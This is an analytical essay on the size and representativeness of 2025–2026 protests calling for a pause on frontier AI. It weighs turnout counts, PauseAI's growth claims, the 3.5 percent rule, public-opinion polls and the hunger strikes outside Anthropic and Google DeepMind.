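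The accounts agree more closely on arrests. After the opening-bell ceremony in New York, a smaller group sat down in front of the Nasdaq entrance and refused to move. Police warned them several times and then arrested four, according to MetroToday. In Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*, the organizers mention "several" arrests. Police in San Francisco also arrested four people and, according to Katsuyama, cited them. Arrests are easier to count than crowds because officers deal with each person individually, but neither the number of arrests nor the size of a blockade shows how many people support a protest.

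The two cities together had about 66 protesters by the lower San Francisco figure and at least 130 by the higher one. Either total is small for an event that made news around the world. Comparing a low estimate for one protest with a high estimate for a later protest of the same size could make the movement appear to have doubled.

### Members, staff and money

Turnout also depends on what an organization can afford. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since it started in 2023, about $200,000 a year. With that money it built groups in more than 15 countries, attracted "thousands of supporters and volunteers", and ran one campaign across 12 national groups at once.

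Most of those thousands are probably not very active, judging by the British figures. In early 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who came to events fairly reliably when asked. London has more PauseAI members than any other city, so chapters elsewhere are presumably smaller.

The figure of 100 reliable volunteers lets us try Lohmann's discount, which subtracts the people who would have come anyway. If about 150 people marched with PauseAI in February and up to 100 of them were regulars, the unexpected turnout was about 50. The true number could be higher, since PauseAI UK estimated its number of regulars after the march and may have recruited some of them there. PauseAI UK also says that many of its members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning, which would make their presence more informative than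 that of seasoned activists.

PauseAI UK wants 10,000 volunteers who each give five hours a month. Its director, Miller, estimated that the group had around a 20 percent chance of reaching that goal before AI transforms society if its staff and funding stayed the same, and around a 50 percent chance if it had ten staff.

PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, and the international organization could pay for it only until the end of June 2026, after which the British group had to raise its own funds. The international organization was due to run out of money in October 2026, according to da Rui and Fournes. It is unclear whether it found more. PauseAI UK held a march in late November, so it had not collapsed, but volunteers can hold a march without paid staff. Membership and budget figures for Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Irreplaceable are harder to find.

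Low turnout is weaker evidence of public indifference when the organizers have a small budget, because many people who would have marched may never have heard about the march. For the same reason, if a donor gave PauseAI ten million dollars and its crowds then tripled, the growth would reflect the extra money more than any change in public opinion.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

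PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Miller has said that each protest is bigger than the last, which he takes as a sign that AI safety is rapidly becoming a priority for the public. If he is right, the growth in attendance matters more than the small size of the crowds in 2026.

The claim rests on few numbers:

- By early 2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.
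- A protest in February 2025 was smaller than the trend predicted.
- The march in February 2026 drew about 300, or about 150 if one counts only PauseAI's half.

If the earlier record was 50 people and dates from early 2025, growth to 300 in a year means doubling every 4.6 months, and growth to 150 means doubling every 7.6 months. Both doubling times are longer if the record was set earlier. The calculation depends too heavily on whom to count at a single march to establish a growth rate. PauseAI UK mostly accepts this. It says that nobody should take the seven months seriously as a specific number, but that the protests are growing and the growth is speeding up. It adds that sign-ups, which it counts for PauseAI alone, show a similar trend.

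Miller's explanation for the weak protest in February 2025 is more damaging to his reading of the trend. He says he was busy and put much less work into organizing it, and that attendance always tracks the work put in. PauseAI UK also holds conferences, partly because people sign up for them more readily, and then directs attendees to a protest around the same time. These are sensible ways to run a campaign, but if attendance rises with effort, the growth may reflect better organizing, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from a change in public opinion.

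Starting from 300 people at the end of February, a doubling every seven months implies about 600 by the end of September 2026. PauseAI UK also wanted its next big protest to be at least twice the size of the February march. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes campaigners gathering outside Downing Street in September, but the turnout is unknown, so the protest doesn't confirm or refute the forecast. The few dozen people in San Francisco that week don't test it either, because the forecast is about Britain.

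The London march in late November drew "hundreds" of people, according to *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's version of a report by the news agency Anadolu. The Russian state news agency TASS reported about 1,000 protesters outside Downing Street, most of them young, according to *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ* on the Russian regional news site Подмосковье сегодня. The two agencies were probably describing the same march. No other count supports the figure of 1,000, so it deserves some caution.

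Whether the march kept up with the trend depends on which February figure one starts from:

| Turnout in February 2026 | Implied by late September 2026 | Implied by 21 November 2026 | A million marchers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's half) | 300 | About 360 | Mid-2033 |
| 300 (PauseAI's count) | 600 | About 715 | End of 2032 |
| 500 (Pull the Plug's estimate) | 1,000 | About 1,190 | Mid-2032 |

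A crowd of 1,000 would exceed the forecast based on PauseAI's count and fall somewhat short of the one based on Pull the Plug's. "Hundreds" could mean 300, which would be no growth, or 900, which would be faster growth than PauseAI UK claimed. The November march is therefore compatible with continued doubling but doesn't prove it. A count by the organizers, made the same way as in February, would be much more useful than either agency's estimate.

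Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* announces another London march for 5 December 2026. The march is also about surveillance, copyright, data centers and the environment, which should attract a larger crowd even if no more people want a pause. Its turnout therefore won't be a clean test of PauseAI UK's trend.

### The road to a million marchers

PauseAI UK has described a future in which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister has to respond by opening negotiations for a global pause. If turnout starts at 300 and doubles every seven months, the time needed is

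7 × log₂(1,000,000 / 300) ≈ 82 months

or nearly seven years from February 2026. After three years, in February 2029, the crowd would be about 10,600. The starting figure makes little difference over such a long period, as the last column of the table shows. The doubling time matters far more. If attendance doubled every 14 months instead, a million marchers would be almost 14 years away. Many people at the AI companies expect the most dangerous systems to arrive long before either date, and so do many of the protesters.

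PauseAI UK's scenario doesn't rely on steady doubling, because it assumes that a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens millions of people and that an existing organization can then quickly bring them into the streets. Crowds sometimes grow that way, as Leipzig's did in 1989. But the forecast depends mainly on whether such a disaster happens, and the growth from five people to a few hundred is hardly evidence about that.

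PauseAI UK also has a theory of why concern should grow. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds form a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold. This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, except that people respond to evidence about AI rather than to the number of others already protesting. The theory doesn't imply a constant doubling time. If evidence built up at a steady pace, the worried share of the population would multiply quickly while it was tiny, and each further doubling would take longer than the last. PauseAI UK expects AI to improve exponentially, which might offset this slowdown. Even so, the theory predicts how many people will worry, and most people who worry about AI have never been to a protest.

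Even very large protests may not achieve their aims. On 15 February 2003, about 750,000 people by the police estimate, and up to two million by the organizers', marched in London against the coming invasion of Iraq. Tony Blair's government joined the invasion the following month.

### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists in many movements cite a more precise target, getting 3.5 percent of the population to take part, which comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns had failed when peak participation was at least 3.5 percent of the population.

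In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States it is about 12 million. The 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 were equal to about one in 230,000 of Britain's population. The march would have to grow about 8,000-fold to reach 3.5 percent. Even the million marchers in PauseAI UK's scenario would be less than half the number needed.

There are good reasons not to apply the 3.5 percent figure to AI. It describes a small number of very large campaigns, and it is not necessarily a threshold. Chenoweth has since identified two campaigns that passed it and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in 2011. Campaigns may also have grown large because the regime was already weak and widely hated, in which case their size was partly a sign that it was about to fall.

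The goals are different too. A government falls when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop following orders, and a huge crowd makes both more likely because it contains their friends and relatives. An AI company depends on investors, customers, electricity and a few thousand skilled employees, rather than on the obedience of the general population. The marchers in San Francisco on 17 September called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, which is probably the closest equivalent to asking soldiers to desert. If a few hundred important researchers quit, they might slow the work more than several million marchers could, even though they would be a negligible share of any country's population.

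It is also unclear which population the 3.5 percent should be measured against. For a campaign to topple a dictator, the obvious choice is the country's population. In Britain, 3.5 percent is 2.4 million people, and a crowd that size might force the British government to act. But most frontier AI companies are American, and a pause that covered only Britain would leave them free to carry on. If the population is everyone whom frontier AI might affect, 3.5 percent is nearly 300 million people.

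The 3.5 percent figure also concerns whether campaigns succeed, which is separate from whether the public accepts what they oppose. Many successful campaigns in Chenoweth's data fell well short of 3.5 percent, so a movement below that level can still have most of the public on its side. A movement that reached it would be much stronger evidence of lost public acceptance than any AI protest so far.

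## Who the protesters are and whether the public agrees with them

Protesters can represent the public by resembling it, with roughly the same mix of ages, jobs and politics, or by sharing its opinions. A group can do either without the other. For example, a parliament of elderly lawyers may vote the way most citizens want. Someone who dismisses the AI protesters as students and computer scientists is arguing only that they don't resemble the public, which might still agree with them.

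### Surveying a crowd

Sociologists can't get a list of the people at a march, so they sample the crowd as it moves. Usually, a team spreads out along the route and a supervisor picks people by a fixed rule, such as one person from every fifth row. Without the rule, interviewers tend to approach people who look friendly. Each chosen person gets a questionnaire to fill in at home, and some also answer a few questions on the spot. Most people never return the questionnaire, but few refuse the short interview, so researchers can use the interviews to check whether, for example, older marchers were more likely to return the questionnaire.

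Nobody seems to have published a survey like this of an AI protest or of PauseAI's members, though one would be cheap to run. If 100 randomly chosen people at a march of 300 answered, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, small enough to tell whether AI researchers made up a tenth or half of the crowd. For now, most of what outsiders know about the protesters comes from the few whom reporters happened to interview.

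### The people reporters met

At the London march in February 2026, Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician named Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe but found the pace of progress alarming. When asked for his main concern, he cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

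The San Francisco march in July drew university students, people who work in the AI industry and longtime residents, according to Hindustan Times. One of the marchers, Aleesa Carbo, studies at Johns Hopkins University and holds a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, some of whom go on to work at companies such as Anthropic. She believes in the technology's potential but worries that even the people who build the most powerful systems don't fully understand them.

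Students organized a protest in Prague for PauseAI's Czech branch on the last day of the summer holidays. They hoped for at least 500 people, but a few dozen at most came, according to Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*, which described the speakers' opinions and fears as a goulash.

These profiles show that illustrators and AI researchers attend the same marches, but not in what proportions. A reporter who wants variety will interview one illustrator, one musician and one engineer even if nine-tenths of the crowd are engineers. Transformer's reporter gathered more informative evidence than any single profile by asking some marchers about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute had dominated the week's headlines, but those marchers hadn't been following it. People who follow AI closely would have known about it, so the march had probably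 attracted some newcomers.

Skeptics suspect that the newcomers are taking part in a campaign designed by insiders. Many people who worry about extinction from AI have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that effective altruists fund. It also reports that Irreplaceable doesn't disclose its donors and was recruiting organizers at $2,000 a week, each responsible for about a dozen campuses. The article quotes a skeptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid imitation of a grassroots movement.

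Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism. Paying organizers is normal, and unions and climate groups do it too. A student who walks out of class because a paid organizer told her about the event may be sincere, but paid recruiting raises expected turnout, whatever students in general think.

Because so many of the walkouts took place on campuses, the participants were probably much younger than the public, but it's unclear whether this made them more worried than average. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a similar result from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, in which 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for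 society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and over. But the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the reverse, with concern rising from 41 percent of likely voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and older. AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, while the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels, so the finding that young people are more worried is more likely to be right. However, the questions also differed, and a student may worry about what AI will do to her career but not about what it will do to humanity.

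### The partners in the October walkout

Irreplaceable named 22 partner organizations for the walkout on 20 October. They include National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, as well as Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race and Evitable, work mainly on AI. This is a much wider range of causes than PauseAI has ever brought together.

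The range of political views is narrower. Nearly all the partners whose politics are easy to identify are progressive, and none is a well-known conservative organization. Worry about AI is more evenly spread. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. To resemble the worried public, a coalition would need to include some churches, veterans' groups and Republican county committees.

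An organization's name on a list of partners is also weak evidence of its members' views, because adding the name takes little effort and leaders can usually do it without asking the members. The union's participation doesn't establish how many nurses support the walkout, though they may well support it.

The union's own complaint is mostly about hospitals. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces its distrust to an electronic records system that the hospital chain Kaiser Permanente introduced in California in 2004. Nurses objected when such systems began to replace conversations between staff and to influence decisions about discharge times and staffing. The union now argues that AI in hospitals raises false alarms, misses things a nurse would notice and is biased against patients from underserved communities. The union doesn't rule out that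 AI could help nurses.

In August 2026 the union also joined protests against Palantir, a data analysis company. National Nurses United's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* (2026) demands that hospitals and elected officials cut ties with the company, which it calls a threat to democracy and human rights. Palantir is not competing to train the most capable general-purpose models, and much hospital software has little to do with them. Nurses could win all of these arguments without changing what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

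### One demand, several complaints

Participants in the walkout gave many different reasons. Genevieve Morrison, who organized the walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, talked to Denver7 about the climate, students using AI to cheat on homework, and computer engineers who had studied for four years only to find that AI could write code. At the rally outside the Public Utilities Commission in downtown Denver, the organizer called for a statewide moratorium and for limits on data centers. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association wanted "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News (2026).

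The campaign also raised the risk of human extinction. On an early version of its walkout page, Irreplaceable said that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profit. Above this it quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade.

Stop the AI Race, one of the partners, proposes that every company stop training more powerful systems but keep running the ones it has. Supposing that companies did this is one way to tell these complaints apart.

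| Complaint | Who raised it | Would the halt settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Students cheat with chatbots | Walkout organizer in Golden, Colorado | No, existing chatbots can already do the homework |
| Hospital software overrides nurses' judgment | National Nurses United | No, hospitals could keep the software |
| AI copies artists' work | Illustrators in London | Mostly not, because companies could keep using models already trained on it |
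| AI takes coding jobs | Walkout organizer in Golden, Colorado | Partly, since existing systems already write code but would stop improving |
| Data centers use water and power | Marchers in London | Partly, since companies would need fewer new ones |
| AI could wipe out humanity | PauseAI's leaders and others | Largely, for as long as the halt lasted |

Of the protesters' concerns, only the fear of extinction is mainly about frontier development. The others are about how people use AI now or where companies put their buildings, and ordinary rules could settle several of them without halting development.

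Irreplaceable has a decent answer to this, because the rules that would end its freeze could cover homework and hospitals as well as superintelligence. The nurse, the illustrator and the AI researcher also share the complaint that a few companies are making decisions that affect them without asking them. Irreplaceable puts "a say" first among its three aims, followed by "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown". Only the slowdown is specifically about preventing dangerous new systems.

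The group combines these complaints deliberately. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to turn existing anger about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children into a movement that can win binding federal rules by 2030. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on surveys in five countries, supports this approach. It recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, because this would bring more people into the movement and so create political demand for measures against larger risks too. That may be good strategy, but if organizers recruit people over concerns such as electricity bills, the size of the crowd can't show how many of them object to the training of more powerful models.

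Public opinion can also shift on one of these complaints without shifting on AI as a whole. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to a data center near people's homes rose 12 points in four months, to 61 percent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years stayed at 39 percent.

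Irreplaceable's model is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which also united people who agreed on little else. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026) lists radical pacifists, retired admirals, labor unions and balanced-budget hawks among the campaign's supporters. All of them wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, and a freeze would have done that. But many of the people who walked out in October wanted something that a halt to frontier training wouldn't deliver. The nuclear campaigners also put their demand on the ballot. It won 59 percent of the vote in three districts of western Massachusetts in 1980, and later versions passed almost everywhere in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. With similar results for an AI freeze, campaigners would have much less need to argue about who was in the crowd.

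### What happens when pollsters ask about a pause

Several pollsters have asked the public about something close to what PauseAI or Irreplaceable wants.

In summer 2025, the survey company Verasight told respondents that some experts wanted companies to stop work for a while on AI that would do most tasks better than people, until regulations were stronger. Two-thirds were in favor, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The same year, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The institute had an interest in the answer because it had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but its result is close to Verasight's.

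Neither question mentioned the drawbacks a pause might have. In September 2026, the polling company Public First, working for Politico, asked people in six countries to choose between pausing further development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing work on more powerful models because of the great benefits they could bring. About half of the respondents in each country chose the pause, according to IRTAFax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

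The AI Policy Institute asked American voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is nearly what PauseAI demands. Some questions asked voters to choose between the ban and no regulation, and others between the ban and mandatory safety standards.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause until stronger regulations | 67% in favor, 16% opposed |
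| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause or continue | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

In Public First's poll, more people supported a pause than continuing in all six countries, and the lowest support for a pause in any country was higher than the highest support for continuing. That is a good result for the protesters, since the question also gave people a reason to oppose one. But only close to half of respondents supported a pause.

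The AI Policy Institute's results are the most revealing because they compare a ban with two alternatives. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 45. As a group, they therefore ranked mandatory standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. A poll that asks only whether people would support a pause can't distinguish those who want one most of all from those who merely prefer it to no regulation.

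In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Activists could cite this figure as overwhelming support for a pause, and companies could cite the 21 percent as proof that hardly anyone wants one. But the two questions are about different systems, since AI might be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when offered no alternative, so the 82 percent is more likely to overstate support than the 21 percent.

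The protesters can reply that voters may prefer mandatory standards, but the American government imposes few binding rules on frontier AI, so voters' real choice is closer to one between a ban and no regulation. They can add that standards requiring companies to prove they could control their systems would amount to a pause if no company could do so. Both points are fair, and they make the protesters' demand look like an acceptable second choice for most American voters rather than a fringe position. But they don't make it the majority's first choice, and a government that passed strict standards would probably satisfy many of the people who told pollsters they would support a pause.

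More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, in which 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development and 13 percent said it would be bad. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,051 adults that month, which found that people wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI to compete, and do so faster than China.

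By September, however, wanting AI to slow down no longer showed that someone opposed the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace, and 69 percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. Someone who told a pollster that slowing down was a good idea might have been agreeing with either Amodei or the protesters outside Anthropic.

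### Agreeing without caring much

Pollsters can measure support for a pause more easily than salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when nobody is asking about it. A voter can support a pause but choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but they could predict this without planning to change their own vote. Where AI did come up in the 2026 midterm campaigns, the issue was largely data centers.

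If salience is low, 67 percent support for a pause doesn't imply that 67 percent would be angry without one. Low salience would also help explain why so few supporters march.

Public concern hasn't followed the same trend as the protests either. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. It then stayed about the same, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Over those last three years, PauseAI's protests grew from about five people to a few hundred.

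That makes better organizing a more likely explanation for the growth of the marches than rising public worry. But the half who were already worried may have become more so, which Pew's question doesn't measure. And since Pew asked about AI in daily life, people could have become more afraid of future systems without changing their answer.

### The case that the protesters are a vocal minority

The best argument against the protesters' claim to speak for the public is that so many people choose to use AI. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people alive. Most of them could stop at any time, but they come back every week. Economists often trust this kind of behavior more than survey answers.

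People also use AI for ordinary, useful things. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60 percent of Americans surveyed had used it to look up an answer, 30 percent to get health advice and 29 percent to help with work. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, half said that AI was good for them personally. Together with voters' three-to-one preference for standards over a ban, these results make the public's attitude to AI look somewhat like its attitude to cars. People complain about traffic and want seat belts and speed limits, but they keep driving. On this view, the protesters are a small group with unusual fears and good organizers, who make their crowds look bigger by including people who are angry about something else.

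Much of this argument is plausible. It fits the CBS News poll well, and it explains why the marches stay small without assuming that millions of sympathizers stay home. Its weakest part is the inference that people who use a product accept the risks of building its successors.

A person who uses ChatGPT to plan meals has chosen an existing system, but she hasn't been asked about the next one, and refusing to use the current one wouldn't protect her from it. Deleting the app would make almost no difference to what OpenAI builds, so she faces the same free-rider problem as a sympathizer who skips a march. Similarly, someone who wants fewer oil wells may drive to work because their town has no buses. Some users have even less choice because their employer expects them to use AI or their classmates use it.

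Using AI does not necessarily mean accepting it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, half of the respondents thought AI was good for them personally and 57 percent thought it was bad for society, so some people must believe both. Hubinger is a more extreme example, since he works at Anthropic while thinking that AI may well kill everyone. If he can hold that belief and help run the company's safety research, someone else can surely hold it and use a chatbot.

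Heavy use is good evidence that people tolerate current AI products, and subscriptions help pay for the next ones. Activists who claim that the public has rejected AI companies altogether have to explain why so many people pay these companies every month. The narrower claim that the public never agreed to the next products is consistent with those payments, but activists who make it would still have to persuade the two-thirds of voters who prefer strict rules to a ban.

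## The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, at least three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of frontier AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, who later started Stop the AI Race, and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind in London. Some accounts mention a fourth striker in India, but details are scarce. Because so few people took part, the strikes' value as evidence lies mainly in what the men gave up, what they asked for and how the companies reacted.

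### Who fasted, and for how long

| Striker | Place | First day | Last day | Why he stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter, 45 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September | About 30 September | His body "was beginning to shut down" |
| Michaël Trazzi, 29 | Google DeepMind, London | 5 September | 11 September | He fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop |
| Denys Sheremet, 25 | Google DeepMind, London | 7 September | Later in September | Unclear |

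Reporters disagree about some of these dates. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Reichstadter ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on the evening of 31 August and set up his folding chair the next day. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* puts his eighth day on a Tuesday, which would make 2 September the first, though he may have been counting only complete days. 1 September is better supported because the Standard gives details of his last meal.

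The accounts from London conflict more seriously. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* reports that Sheremet led the strike from 5 September and Trazzi briefly joined him, but this reverses their roles. Trazzi announced his own strike on 5 September. When Waite (2025) interviewed both men for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* on Trazzi's fourth day, Sheremet had been there for only a day. Sheremet had planned to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, and he stopped before Reichstadter did.

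Reichstadter took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and he coached Sheremet on the regimen over a video call. According to Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, his body was burning fat for energy by the ninth day. Going thirty days without food is dangerous, though people have survived longer. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lasted between 46 and 73 days.

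In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), Reichstadter described his body shutting down. He and Trazzi both ended their hunger strikes for reasons other than a company meeting their demands.

### Two very different demands

In his opening statement, posted on the online forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop "their reckless actions" immediately. He also asked them to repair the harm already done, do everything they could to end the race to more powerful AI, and make sure the public knew of the danger. On the first day, he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting.

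His conditions for ending the strike were much less demanding than the changes he wanted from the company. He told the Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, and told Wilkins that he wanted Anthropic either to stop work or to give him an explanation "to my face". Amodei could have ended the strike by meeting him briefly, without changing the company's research.

In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet made the same request. In an open letter, Trazzi specified that the other companies included those in China. He told Waite that he had looked for a request that would make the world better but that Hassabis might agree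 to within a couple of weeks.

Trazzi complained that many people misunderstood his demand, and some of the reporting was muddled. The Standard likened his conditional demand to Reichstadter's, which had no condition. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) quotes Trazzi asking for a promise not to *release* more frontier models if the other labs stopped too. That is weaker than a promise to halt development, because a company could keep it while training more powerful systems for its own use. Trazzi's written statements say development, so that is the fairer version of his demand.

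The two demands also reflect different views of the companies. Reichstadter told Wilkins that "none of these companies have a right to do what they're doing", a direct denial of their legitimacy. Trazzi's demand is compatible with thinking DeepMind is a decent company in a bad situation. When Samin, a critic on LessWrong, accused him of making a villain of Hassabis, Trazzi denied it.

### Silence from the top, conversations at the door

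Neither company publicly answered the demands. Particle News' *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause* reports that neither immediately responded to reporters' requests for comment in the first week. Gazetteer SF reports that Reichstadter had heard nothing from Amodei when he ended his hunger strike. Morgan (2026) writes in *Inside the AI resistance* that both companies failed to respond to the strikes.

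The executives may have stayed silent because they thought the strikers unimportant, or because they worried that meeting one hunger striker would attract others. Trazzi's request could also have troubled DeepMind's lawyers, since competition law restricts what rivals may promise one another about their products. The silence is consistent with all of these explanations, so it doesn't establish that the executives felt contempt for the strikers or feared them.

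According to Trazzi's posts, a close colleague of Hassabis passed the open letter on to him. Trazzi wrote that one could assume Hassabis had read it, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that. Four months later, in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a collective pause, and he replied "I think so." That is fairly close to what Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced Hassabis's answer.

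Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby office stopped to talk to the London strikers, and a part-time researcher came out during Waite's interview to ask what the protest was about. Many others walked past looking at the floor. Trazzi later said that DeepMind employees had supported the strike internally. This is plausible, but he gave no number and had an obvious interest in saying so.

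The protests were aimed partly at employees from the start. In a comment on Reichstadter's strike, Trazzi gave several reasons for protesting outside Anthropic, even though he considered it the more safety-conscious company. He said many of its staff cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more internal debate there than elsewhere. He believed such employees had been one of the two main sources of pressure on Anthropic the year before over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the risks of AI, so Trazzi expected him to look inconsistent if the company treated a striker badly. Trazzi also thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

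The meeting never happened. Trazzi also predicted that strikes would begin outside other labs, which came true, partly because he started one.

Reichstadter put the same hope in religious terms. He told Sheremet the story of Abraham, who bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity. If ten senior researchers had resigned, the strike would have been a remarkable success even if the public never heard of it. No one has tied any such resignations to the strike.

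### What a fast is evidence of

The strikes are very good evidence that the strikers meant what they said, since few people would go 30 days without food for a cause they didn't believe in. They also count against the view of some critics that talk of extinction is marketing for AI companies. Marketing may explain why an executive would talk about extinction, but not why Reichstadter, a former jewelry dealer, would go on hunger strike over it. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) reports that he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about AI.

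The strikers' sincerity doesn't show that they are right or that many people agree with them. If one in a billion of the world's roughly six billion adults were willing to go on hunger strike over AI, there would be about six hunger strikers, more than the three known to have taken part in September 2025. There could easily be three strikers whether most people were angry about AI or happy with it, so the likelihood ratio of the strikes as evidence of lost public acceptance is very close to 1.

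Reichstadter's history makes his strike even less informative about the public. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He had also blocked OpenAI's doors before he fasted outside Anthropic. In Lohmann's model he is plainly one of the extremists whose participation an observer should discount, because he protests at great cost over several issues. (That his AI strike lasted twice as long as his climate strike might mean he considered AI the greater emergency.)

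Trazzi and Sheremet are somewhat more informative because they knew more about the technology than most marchers do. Trazzi had worked on AI safety research for three years, and Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI after deciding that the main problem was the companies' race rather than anything technical. But neither had worked at DeepMind, and both relied on public warnings from people such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, so they added little independent evidence about what was happening inside the company.

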